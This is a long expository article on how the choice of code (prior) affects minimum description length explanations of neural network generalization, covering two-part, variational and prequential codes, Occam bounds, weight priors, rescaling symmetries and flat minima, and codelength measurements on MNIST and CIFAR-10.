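# How the choice of code affects description-length explanations of neural network generalization

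## What is the description length of a neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. The network generalizes if it also labels new examples correctly. Many networks do so even though they have enough weights to memorize every label in their training set. One explanation, based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, is that a network generalizes when describing the network and the training labels together takes fewer bits than describing the labels alone. The network's description length is the number of bits in that joint description used to describe the network. It depends on the code, which is the rule that turns a network into a string of bits.

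Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known version of the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The network correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the separate test images. They then trained the same architecture with the same settings on random labels. It fitted all 50,000 of these labels too, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. The architecture, number of weights and optimizer were the same in both runs, so none of them alone can explain why the network trained on true labels generalized.

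A decade later, *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still lists generalization as a central puzzle of deep learning. It also reports that networks that memorize the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on others. Wilson (2025), however, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that decades-old theory already explains generalization. According to this theory, a model flexible enough to fit noise can still generalize if something favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. This explanation requires a definition of simplicity, and MDL provides one, measured in bits.

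Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978, based on the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. MDL chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D given the hypothesis. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied this idea to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They argued that a network generalizes well if its weights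 contain much less information than the training outputs do.

### Sending labels to someone who has the inputs

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes the usual setting for classifiers, in which Alice sends Bob a message. Both have the same n inputs, such as images, but only Alice has the labels. She must send Bob the labels without error, in as few bits as she can. The inputs don't count toward the message's length because the task is only to predict labels from inputs.

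Without a network, Alice can spend log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits on each label of a ten-category dataset, or about 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10. Suppose instead that she and Bob both hold a network that gives each possible label y of an input x a probability p(y | x). Then a standard result of information theory lets her send all the labels in

−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. A label to which the network gave probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6. This sum is also the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training minimizes. The difficulty is that Bob does not have the trained network. Alice trained it on labels he has never seen, so she has to convey the network as well, and those bits count.

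The protocol already distinguishes the two networks of Zhang and colleagues. Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that random labels are almost never compressible, because there are far fewer short bit strings than possible sets of labels. For 50,000 random labels in ten categories, the chance that a code fixed in advance saves more than 21 of the 166,000 bits is below one in a million. Once a network has memorized such labels, encoding them with it takes almost no bits, so describing the network itself must take nearly all of the 166,000. With true labels the total can be much shorter, and Blier and Ollivier found codes that achieve this.

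### Choosing a code is choosing a prior

Bob receives one long string of bits and has to cut it into its parts. He can do so without separators if no codeword is the beginning of another. Such a code is a prefix code, and MDL uses no other kind. Kraft's inequality, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states in full, determines which lengths are possible. A prefix code that gives each object u a codeword of L(u) bits exists if and only if

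Σᵤ 2^(−L(u)) ≤ 1.

The inequality limits how many short codewords a code can have, because the terms 2^(−L(u)) must add up to at most 1. A one-bit codeword contributes a half, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. Since the terms are also positive, we can read them as probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution P has a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(u), rounded up to whole bits. A distribution fixed before seeing the data is a prior, so every code for networks corresponds to a prior over networks, and vice versa.

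Four objects are enough to see what this involves. Let a, b, c and d be four networks. Grünwald's example of a fixed-length code gives each of four objects two bits. A second code favours a:

| Network | Even code | Implied prior | Uneven code | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | 01 | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| c | 10 | 1/4 | 110 | 1/8 |
| d | 11 | 1/4 | 111 | 1/8 |

Both codes reach the limit set by Kraft's inequality. The uneven code shortens the codeword for a by one bit and lengthens those for c and d by one bit each. If a and d fit the training labels equally well, the even code gives them equal description lengths, while the uneven code makes the description of a two bits shorter. If Alice and Bob swap the codewords of a and d, the description of d is two bits shorter instead. All of these codes satisfy Kraft's inequality, so it gives no reason to prefer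 one over another. Anyone who adopts the uneven code has in effect assigned a probability of one half to network a before looking at any data.

### Three codes for a network

In a two-part code, Alice first sends the weights, written θ, and then the labels, encoded with the network that has those weights. The codelength is

L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

where L(θ) is the length of the weights under some code on which she and Bob have agreed. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, define a two-part code by three ingredients: a countable set of hypotheses, such as all weight settings at some finite precision; a mapping from hypotheses to functions, which the architecture supplies; and a prior over the hypotheses. With that prior, L(θ) is −log₂ of the probability of θ, and minimizing the total amounts to finding the most probable weights given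 the data, in the Bayesian sense.

The obvious way to measure L(θ) is to count 32 bits for each weight, as computers commonly store them. For the 1,649,402 weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier, that comes to about 53 million bits, some 300 times the number needed to send the labels without a network. A useful two-part code has to use fewer bits, for instance by rounding the weights coarsely or leaving many of them out. Rounding shortens L(θ) but usually lengthens the code for the labels, because the rounded network predicts them less well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the chosen precision affects this trade-off.

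A variational code avoids having to settle on one exact value for each weight. Alice and Bob agree on a prior α over weights. Training gives Alice a second distribution, β, which is wide for weights whose exact values hardly matter and narrow for those that must be precise. The codelength is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)],

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The term KL(β ‖ α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over the same draws.

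Bits-back coding shows how a divergence between two distributions can be a number of bits that someone could send. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the argument to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp. Alice needs random bits to draw θ from β, and she takes them from an unrelated message that she also wants Bob to have. She sends θ with the code that corresponds to the prior α, which takes −log₂ α(θ) bits, and then sends the labels using θ. Bob decodes both. He now has everything Alice had when she trained, so he can repeat her procedure to get β and work out which bits led her to pick θ. This gives him −log₂ β(θ) bits of the unrelated message, which Alice doesn't have to send separately. Subtracting them from the length of the code for θ leaves KL(β ‖ α) bits on average. The precision to which she writes θ doesn't affect this difference,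 because each extra digit adds equally to the bits she sends and the bits Bob recovers.

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training narrows it to a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The divergence is then about 2.8 bits, compared with 32 bits in the computer's format. If training left the distribution unchanged, the divergence would be 0. If Alice and Bob had agreed on a prior with standard deviation 10, the divergence for the same trained weight would be about 5.9 bits. Any β gives a valid codelength, and the Bayesian posterior gives the shortest. For networks of ordinary size the posterior is intractable, so practitioners search a simpler family, commonly normal distributions that treat the weights as independent.

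With a prequential code, Alice never sends a weight. She and Bob agree beforehand on an untrained network and on the entire training procedure, including the random seed, so that both will get identical results from identical data. Alice sends the first few labels at the plain rate of log₂ 10 bits each. Both then train on those labels. Alice encodes the next label with the probabilities that her network now gives, Bob decodes it with his identical copy, both train again with the new label included, and so on to the end. The codelength is

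−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ̂ᵢ₋₁),

where θ̂ᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 labelled examples. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so in practice the labels go in blocks. Yang and colleagues used 40 blocks of growing size. The total is small if the network predicts well after few examples. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note, it depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate penalty for the complexity of the model.

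Once Bob has all the labels, he can train one last time and obtain Alice's final network, so the message must have conveyed the network too. To isolate that part, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the length of the message and subtracts the number of bits the labels would take under a fully trained network. On a plot of bits per label against examples seen, the difference is the area between the falling curve and the level at which it settles. Yang and colleagues prove that a closely related quantity, the prequential regret, is on average at least the description length of the trained weights, measured using the distribution over weights that the training procedure produces as the labels vary. Their proof assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, and that knowing its weights still leaves considerable uncertainty about those labels.

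### From codelength to test error

What connects a short description to performance on new data is a theorem, the Occam bound. Fix a code for networks before seeing any data, and let the n training examples be independent draws from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network h satisfies

test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Test error is the expected error rate on new examples from the same source, and L(h) is the codelength of the network without the labels. Wilson states the bound with a prior P(h) instead of a code. The two versions agree when L(h) = −log₂ P(h).

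For one network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that test error exceeds training error by more than t to exp(−2nt²). The proof then gives each network its own margin t, just wide enough to bring this limit down to δ · 2^(−L(h)). Solving for t gives the square root in the bound, so networks with shorter codewords get smaller margins. The chance that any network exceeds its margin is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most δ by Kraft's inequality. The argument fails if someone designs the code after seeing the data, because they could then give the one-bit codeword to whichever network happened to fit.

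With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a network described in 1,000 bits has a margin of 8.3 percentage points, and one described in 10,000 bits has a margin of 26. Beyond about 144,000 bits, the margin exceeds 100 points and the bound is vacuous, as it is for the 53-million-bit description of the CIFAR-10 classifier. For networks with no training errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* proves a sharper bound with a margin of (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, or 1.4 points for the 1,000-bit network. The corresponding bound for the variational code is the PAC-Bayes bound. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains that this bound replaces L(h) with the divergence from the prior and applies to networks drawn at random from β.

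### What Alice and Bob settle beforehand

One way to try to avoid choosing a code is to use the shortest description of any kind. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed reference machine, meaning a universal computer or a general-purpose programming language. K(x) still depends on the machine, but by the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K(x) by at most an additive constant that is the same for all x. No program can compute K(x) for every x.

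Even Kolmogorov complexity depends on a choice of machine. Every definition of a network's description length assumes that Alice and Bob share some information before the message begins, and leaves that information out of the bit count. They always share the inputs, and in all three network codes they share the architecture. A two-part code also requires a shared code for the weights, and a variational code requires a shared prior. For a prequential code, they must share the initialization, the optimizer and its settings, the random seed and the division into blocks. When Wilson uses Kolmogorov complexity in the Occam bound, he includes in the prior the architecture and everything else that does not depend on the data, such as the script that loads and runs the model. Grünwald warned that a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, which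 leaves two-part MDL "in danger of becoming arbitrary" unless some further principle selects the code.

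## How much freedom is there in choosing a code?

Kraft's inequality is the only condition that the codelengths of a prefix code must meet, and it leaves room to give any chosen network a short codeword. Take any prefix code for networks and pick a favourite, for example the CIFAR-10 classifier that memorized random labels. In a new code, the favourite's codeword is 0, and every other network's codeword is a 1 followed by its old codeword. If the first bit is 0, Bob has the favourite. Otherwise he reads on with the old code. The favourite now costs 1 bit, and every other network costs one bit more than before. The new lengths satisfy the inequality, because the favourite contributes a half and the others contribute half of what they did under the old code:

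1/2 + Σ 2^(−(L(u) + 1)) ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 = 1,

where the sum runs over all networks u except the favourite.

The extra bit makes little difference to the other networks. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, it widens the Occam bound's margin for a 1,000-bit network by about 0.004 percentage points. The favourite's own margin is 0.6 points. Both margins are valid if Alice and Bob fixed the code before they saw the data; choosing it afterwards carries a penalty, which a later section covers. A milder version reserves a probability of 1/1,024 for the favourite. The favourite then takes 10 bits to describe, and every other network's description grows by only about 0.0014 bits.

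The same method works for a whole ranking. If we list the networks in any order and give the i-th a codeword of i − 1 ones followed by a zero, the codeword lengths are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, as a prefix-free code requires. Under this code, the first network on the list is the simplest, the second is the next simplest, and so on.

No code can give most networks short descriptions. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 binary strings of k bits or fewer, counting the empty string, so fewer than 2^(k+1) networks can have a codelength of k or less. For a prefix code the limit is 2^k, since each of these networks contributes at least 2^(−k) to Kraft's sum. The 1,649,402 weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier, at 32 bits each, have about 2^(53 million) possible settings. A prefix code can describe at most 2^1,000 of them in 1,000 bits or fewer, and the choice of code determines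 which ones.

Only the first part of a two-part code, which describes the hypothesis, leaves this freedom. Grünwald explains that once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, there is a principled way to encode the data, with a code length of −log₂ of their probability, but there are no clear guidelines for designing codes for hypotheses. Shaw and colleagues likewise note that for a given neural network architecture, the sender and receiver can adopt any prior over the weights.

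### Shape, width and centre of the weight prior

In practice nobody proposes a code with one favourite network. People choose a standard distribution and apply it to every weight. Hinton and van Camp worked out the cost for a normal (Gaussian) prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If Alice rounds each weight to a grid with spacing t, the probability of a rounded weight w is roughly the height of the bell curve at w times t. Its codelength is therefore about

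log₂(σ√(2π) / t) + w² / (2σ² ln 2).

The first term is the same for every weight, so its total depends only on the number of weights. The second grows with the square of the weight, so minimizing the total codelength amounts to weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on squared weights to the training loss. A Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|w|/b), replaces the second term with |w| / (b ln 2), which gives a penalty on absolute values.

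Which of two networks counts as simpler can depend on which of these two priors we use. Suppose networks A and B have 100 weights each and fit the training labels equally well. A has one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0, while all of B's weights are 0.05. The squared weights sum to 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so under a Gaussian prior of width 0.1, A needs four times as many bits as B beyond the term they share. The absolute values sum to 1 for A and 5 for B, so under a Laplace prior, B needs five times as many bits as A beyond the shared term. The table gives the code lengths in bits for a grid spacing of 0.001.

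| Prior for each weight | Shared by A and B | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 0.1, centre 0 | 797.0 | 72.1 | 18.0 |
| Laplace, scale 0.1, centre 0 | 764.4 | 14.4 | 72.1 |
| Gaussian, width 1, centre 0 | 1,129.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian, width 0.1, centre 0.05 | 797.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |

The ranking reverses between the two priors, with B simpler by 54 bits under the first and A simpler by 58 bits under the second. Both priors are commonly used as penalties. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) observe that penalties of this kind amount to choices of prior belief but "lack a unifying principle" that would settle their shape and weight.

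When A and B fit equally well, changing only the width doesn't change which has the shorter description, but it does change how much better one must fit to make up for weights that take more bits to encode. Suppose A's predictions save 20 bits on the training labels compared with B's. With width 0.1, A's weights take 54 more bits than B's, so B has the shorter total. With width 1, they take only half a bit more, so A has the shorter total. Hinton and van Camp recognized that this tradeoff depends on the relative widths assumed for the weights and for the prediction errors. They advised against guessing the relative widths and suggested trying several values to see which performed best on a validation set of labelled examples held back from training. That is sensible engineering, but part of the success of a code chosen this way comes from measuring generalization directly.

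The Gaussian's centre also affects code length. Moving it to 0.05 gives each of B's weights the shortest code a weight can have under that Gaussian. The centre is usually zero, but one could equally well measure weights from their values before training. That option raises the question of whether initialization supplies a natural code.

A single bell curve also describes some simple patterns badly. Hinton and van Camp gave the example of a network like A, with a few weights near 1 and the rest near 0. They proposed a mixture of several Gaussians, whose positions and widths adapt to the weights during training. If the mixture puts 99% of its probability in a Gaussian of width 0.01 around 0 and 1% in an equally narrow one around 1, A takes about 473 bits in total and B about 2,270. They called a prior fitted to the data "a funny kind of prior", and ignored the bits needed to tell Bob the fitted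 values. That omission is harmless for two or three numbers, but it matters more as the prior adapts more freely, because more of the network's description moves into the prior. Even the mixture doesn't exploit every pattern. B is one number repeated 100 times, so a code with a symbol for repetition could describe it in a few dozen bits. As Shaw and colleagues put it, different measures of description length may capture different types of regularity.

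Duersch and Catanach explain why adding data, which normally reduces the influence of a prior, does little when a model has more parameters than there are observations. With k parameters and n observations, at least k − n independent directions in weight space leave the probability of the data unchanged to first order. Along those directions, the prior alone determines which weights are more plausible. The CIFAR-10 classifier, with 50,000 images, has about 1.6 million such directions.

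### How precisely to write the weights

Halving the grid spacing t adds one bit to every weight. This doesn't affect the comparison between networks of the same size, but if one network has 100 weights and the other has 200, each halving shifts the comparison by 100 bits in favour of the smaller one. A coarse grid can also represent one network exactly and badly distort another. With a spacing of 0.1, Alice can write A exactly, but every weight of B lies halfway between two grid points. She has to round each one to 0 or 0.1, which may change B's predictions completely.

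In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) analyse the best precision for a two-part code. They build a grid of predictive distributions, rather than weights, so that every distribution the network can produce is within a tolerance ε of some grid point in KL divergence. As with rounded weights, a smaller ε shortens the code for the data but lengthens the code for the model. For n independent examples, the best ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a finer grid would separate distributions that are too similar to distinguish with n examples.

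This result specifies how precision should change as data accumulate, but not the constant of proportionality or how to divide the probability among the grid points. Urdshals and colleagues give each point a probability proportional to the volume of weight settings that yield nearly the same predictions. A distribution that many weight settings produce gets a short codeword, so the architecture acts as an implicit prior. They stress that this prior differs greatly from a uniform one over the distributions themselves. The proof also confines the weights to a bounded region, which Alice and Bob must agree on too.

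### Encoding the weights or the function

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, but the codes above describe its weights, and many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 1,000 distinct neurons has 1,000! such arrangements. When Alice sends the weights, she also tells Bob which arrangement she has, and this takes log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,529 bits that he doesn't need.

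A code for functions would avoid this waste. Given a prior P over weight settings on a grid, the implied probability of a function f is the sum of P(θ) over all settings θ that compute f, and its codelength is

L(f) = −log₂ Σ P(θ).

This is never longer than the shortest code for a single setting. If the prior treats all weights alike, the 1,000! arrangements are equally probable, and summing their probabilities saves exactly the 8,529 bits. For a layer with a million incoming weights, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight.

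Other symmetries save more bits. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow rotations of their internal coordinates that later layers can undo. Jiajun He (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, exploited this with bits-back coding, which uses bits from another message to select one of the equivalent rotated versions of the network. On the OPT and Llama-2 families of language models, the method saved 3–5% of the bits at the same numerical precision.

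Such symmetries change the codelength much less under a general-purpose file compressor. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) searched for permutations, rescalings and similar changes that left the outputs of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, exactly the same on the test inputs. With the compressor Zstandard, the best combination found shortened a compressed file of 208.5 million bytes by 14,416 bytes, or 0.007%. With ZipNN, a compressor specialized for network weights, the same change saved 256 bytes. A different edit, which altered the outputs slightly, shortened the Zstandard file but lengthened the ZipNN one, so the two compressors ranked the original and edited networks in opposite orders. These figures show that the codelength varies among exactly equivalent networks, but they don't show how much it could vary, because the search may have missed better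 rearrangements.

Under a Gaussian prior, some equivalent settings have wildly different costs. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with a single hidden ReLU computes

f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

Multiplying w₁ by a positive number λ and dividing w₂ by λ leaves f unchanged for every x. With λ = 10, for example, the weights (1, 1) become (10, 0.1). Under a Gaussian prior of width 1, the description length of the weights is (w₁² + w₂²) / (2 ln 2) bits, plus terms that are the same for both pairs of weights. The rescaling raises the first part from 1.4 bits to 72.1, although the network still computes the same function. Increasing λ further can make the description arbitrarily long.

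Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, use the same one-neuron network to show that the variational code has this problem too. Rescaling the distribution over weights that training produces, while keeping the prior fixed, makes the divergence between them grow roughly as λ². They therefore search for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. For a Gaussian prior centred at 0, there is exactly one best rescaling, and an algorithm that adjusts one neuron at a time finds it. They tested this on networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights trained on handwritten digits, and on one with about 5.2 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value, and the PAC-Bayes bound to about half. Some vacuous bounds became informative without any change to the predictions or the prior.

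They also prove that comparing distributions over functions would give a divergence no larger than any rescaling gives, but this divergence is intractable to compute. Even if it could be computed, it would remove only the differences between weight settings that compute the same function. The comparison between two different functions would still depend on the prior over weights that Alice and Bob started with.

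### Flat minima and the choice of coordinates

Rescaling became prominent through a debate about flat minima. A minimum is a weight setting at which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if the loss stays nearly the same over a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise. In description-length terms, Alice can round the weights of a flat minimum coarsely without spoiling the predictions, so she needs fewer bits to send them. On this view, flat minima should generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces this hypothesis back to 1997 and shows that the usual definitions of flatness can't support it for ReLU networks.

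They apply the rescaling to a whole layer, multiplying its weights by α and dividing those of the next layer by α. Sharpness is often measured by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rescaling divides the curvature in the first layer's directions by α² and multiplies the curvature in the second layer's directions by α². When (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1), for example, the curvature along w₂ rises a hundredfold. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions on new data.

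Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region fails in the opposite way, by making all minima with nonzero weights in both layers infinitely flat. Repeated rescaling creates endless copies of a small low-loss region in new places, and together the copies have infinite volume. A third definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink one layer until the point where all its weights are zero falls within that distance. At that point, the network gives the same output for every input.

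Dinh and colleagues did not dispute that, among minima found by ordinary training, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They also could not construct a similar counterexample for sharpness measured only along randomly chosen directions. Their result shows that flatness cannot explain generalization without a reason for measuring it in one set of weights rather than an equivalent one.

They then changed the coordinates themselves. Instead of a weight w, one can train another quantity from which w can be computed, such as log w if w is positive. A suitable change of coordinates can make any minimum flatter or sharper than the others without changing the functions. They traced the error to the step from description length to flatness. Flatness depends on the coordinates, but the KL divergence between two distributions does not, provided that both are converted to the new coordinates.

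For codes, this means that changing coordinates causes no problem if Alice and Bob convert their prior along with the weights. It does cause a problem if they reuse the same standard formula in the new coordinates, because a Gaussian of width 1 over the natural logarithms of the weights is a different prior from a Gaussian of width 1 over the weights. On an even grid of logarithms, the weights (10, 0.1) take 7.6 more bits to encode than (1, 1), compared with 70.7 more bits under the original prior.

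Later work looked for measures that don't depend on such choices. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed one for flatness. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gave a general method for changes of coordinates, which relabel the points in weight space. It doesn't cover rescaling, which moves to a different point in the same space. The method uses a metric, a rule that assigns a length to each small step in weight space. Multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the metric gives a matrix whose determinant, trace and eigenvalues are the same in all coordinates, provided the Hessian and the metric are both converted correctly when the coordinates change. The most probable weights under a prior, which a two-part code seeks, also stay the same if volume is measured with the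 metric.

Invariance obtained in this way doesn't determine which measure to use. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that any metric will do, including the ordinary Euclidean one, so one must now choose a metric instead of coordinates. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) argues for the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. Čencov proved that this is the only metric invariant under sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose no information about the parameters. But in a network with more weights than it needs, some steps don't change the predictions, so their Fisher length is zero, which a proper metric doesn't allow. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the usual fix, adding a small constant to the matrix, loses the interpretation that made the Fisher metric special.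 The argument for a canonical choice is therefore weaker for large neural networks, which have redundant weights, than for models without them.

### Side information and the training program

Bob can decode the tailored code from the start of this section only if he already has a complete copy of the network that the codeword 0 stands for, which is perhaps 53 million bits long. The tailored code has moved the network's description from the message to the side information. Subtler versions of this are common. If Bob already has a network trained on a related task, for example, he and Alice can centre their prior on its weights, and Alice can send only the differences. Whether to count the older network depends on whether we are asking how much the new network learned from the new labels or how complex it is altogether.

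A training program is another kind of side information. If training is deterministic, anyone with the program and the training data can reproduce the trained network exactly. Alice can thus describe the CIFAR-10 classifier by sending only the labels, about 166,000 bits, plus the program if Bob lacks it. This description is far shorter than 53 million bits, whatever the weights turn out to be, but it does little to explain generalization. It contains all the labels, so it compresses nothing, and its length has the same upper limit for the network that learned the true labels as for the one that memorized random ones.

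Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, drew a different lesson from it. They asked what happens when training isn't deterministic. Networks normally start from small random weights, which determine the outcome where the data don't. The learned function can then be more complex than the data and the program together, because a full description must also include the results of the random choices. They imagined a learner that acquires the rule "32-bit parity with 10,000 exceptions" from a million examples. If chance determines the exceptions, describing the function means specifying 10,000 inputs out of more than four billion. That takes about 200,000 bits, while the parity rule can be stated in a few words.

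Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's remedy was to train many copies of a network from different random starts and average the outputs. The average over infinitely many copies depends only on the data and the program, so its complexity is at most that of the data and the program plus the short instruction to replicate and average. They concluded that averaging almost always lowers the expected complexity and therefore improves generalization.

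To test this, Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld trained networks with 20 hidden neurons to separate two classes of points in the plane, using 200 noisy examples. A disk failure left them with 17 networks, which made between 205 and 254 errors on 1,000 test points, with a mean of 223. The average of the networks made 200 errors, fewer than any single one. A network with no hidden neurons made only 169, about as few as the noise allows. The experiment supports averaging, but it didn't measure complexity, and the best result came from a simpler architecture. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because lowering an upper bound on complexity implies lower complexity only if the bound is close to the true value. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld state this condition for part of their analysis.

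Whether random starting weights add to a network's description length depends on the code. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld count any information these weights contribute to the final function. In the deterministic case treated by Yang and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values. Given that seed, the data determine the trained weights, so the starting weights add no length. In Hinton and van Camp's bits-back coding, Alice sends the random starting weights and Bob recovers the bits that selected them, so the starting weights add no net length.

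## Do different codes rank the same networks differently?

Networks A and B in the previous section swap ranks when a Laplace prior replaces a Gaussian one, but we made up their weights to show that this could happen. Measurements on trained networks address three separate questions: whether two codes give the same labels different lengths, whether minimizing codelength under each code selects different networks, and whether the codes rank two given networks in opposite orders, which is a ranking reversal. Different lengths don't imply different rankings. If one code always takes twice as many bits as another, both rank the networks identically.

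If a search under code X selects network x and a search under code Y selects a different network, y, the two codes must rank x and y in opposite orders, provided that both searches cover the same candidates and find the true minimum. In that case, x has a shorter total description than y under X and a longer one under Y. Few of the experiments below meet both conditions.

### Labels for digits and photographs

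Blier and Ollivier published the best-known comparison of codelengths in 2018. They measured how many bits Alice needs to send the training labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The totals, in thousands of bits (kbits), are meant to include the bits needed to describe the network.

| Code | MNIST, kbits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kbits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
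| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The three two-part rows are lower bounds because they count the bits for the weights but not the bits for the labels. Blier and Ollivier left out the label bits because they took those networks from other groups' publications, which didn't always give the final training loss. In the random-subspace row, training adjusts only a few coordinates in a randomly chosen subspace of weight space, and Alice sends those coordinates at 32 bits each. MNIST needed 290 coordinates and CIFAR-10 needed 2,900. The variational code's figures above come from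 the paper's text and a second table, which agree with each other. The paper's main table gives slightly different figures (22.2 kbits and 98.2% for MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy for CIFAR-10).

On CIFAR-10, the codelength for networks of about 93% accuracy ranges from 45 kbits to more than 428,000 kbits, a factor of over 9,000. The length therefore depends heavily on the code, but the table doesn't show how each code ranks the same networks, because its rows describe different ones. For the variational and prequential codes, Blier and Ollivier tried several networks and reported whichever gave the shortest total. This was a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 6 and 16 filters for the variational code, and a much larger VGG-type network with 13 convolutional layers for the prequential code on CIFAR-10.

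The variational code favours small networks because its divergence term adds up over all the weights. A weight adds no bits only if its distribution after training still equals the prior, and then its random value adds noise to every neuron it feeds. A large network therefore has many weights that either add bits or disturb the predictions. Blier and Ollivier chose the network by codelength alone, and they note that this lowered test accuracy compared with other settings. They connect this to an old criticism that Bayesian methods select models too conservatively. Some accuracy was also lost because they tested the variational networks with weights drawn at random from the trained distribution β instead of using its mean.

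Blier and Ollivier left open why the variational code is so much longer than the prequential one. The variational codelength exceeds the ideal Bayesian codelength by exactly the divergence of β from the true posterior. The optimizer may therefore have failed to find the best β, or the best β in the chosen family may still be a poor match for the posterior. The Bayesian codelength may also be longer than the prequential one. They didn't expect the prior to matter much, since Gaussian priors of various widths and another standard prior gave similar results.

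Standard theory had given no reason to expect such a gap. Under strong assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have the same length up to a constant, namely

n·H(Y|X) + (d/2)·log₂ n,

where H(Y|X) is the unavoidable uncertainty per label, in bits, and d is the number of weights. The CIFAR-10 network in the 32-bit row has about 13.4 million weights. For a network of that size and 50,000 labels, the second term alone is about 104 million bits, over 600 times the cost of sending the labels without a network. The formula assumes, among other things, that different weight settings give different predictions, which is false for neural networks.

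The two codes led to different networks, but this isn't enough to show that they rank the same networks differently, because the candidates and training methods also differed. The paper's tables don't give any network's length under both codes.

### What a prequential codelength depends on

The prequential code assigns a length to a training procedure applied to a particular sequence of labels, so a finished network has a prequential codelength only through the run that produced it. The same architecture can therefore get different lengths from different runs. Blier and Ollivier trained their VGG architecture with and without batch normalization and data augmentation, and the version with both gave the shorter code.

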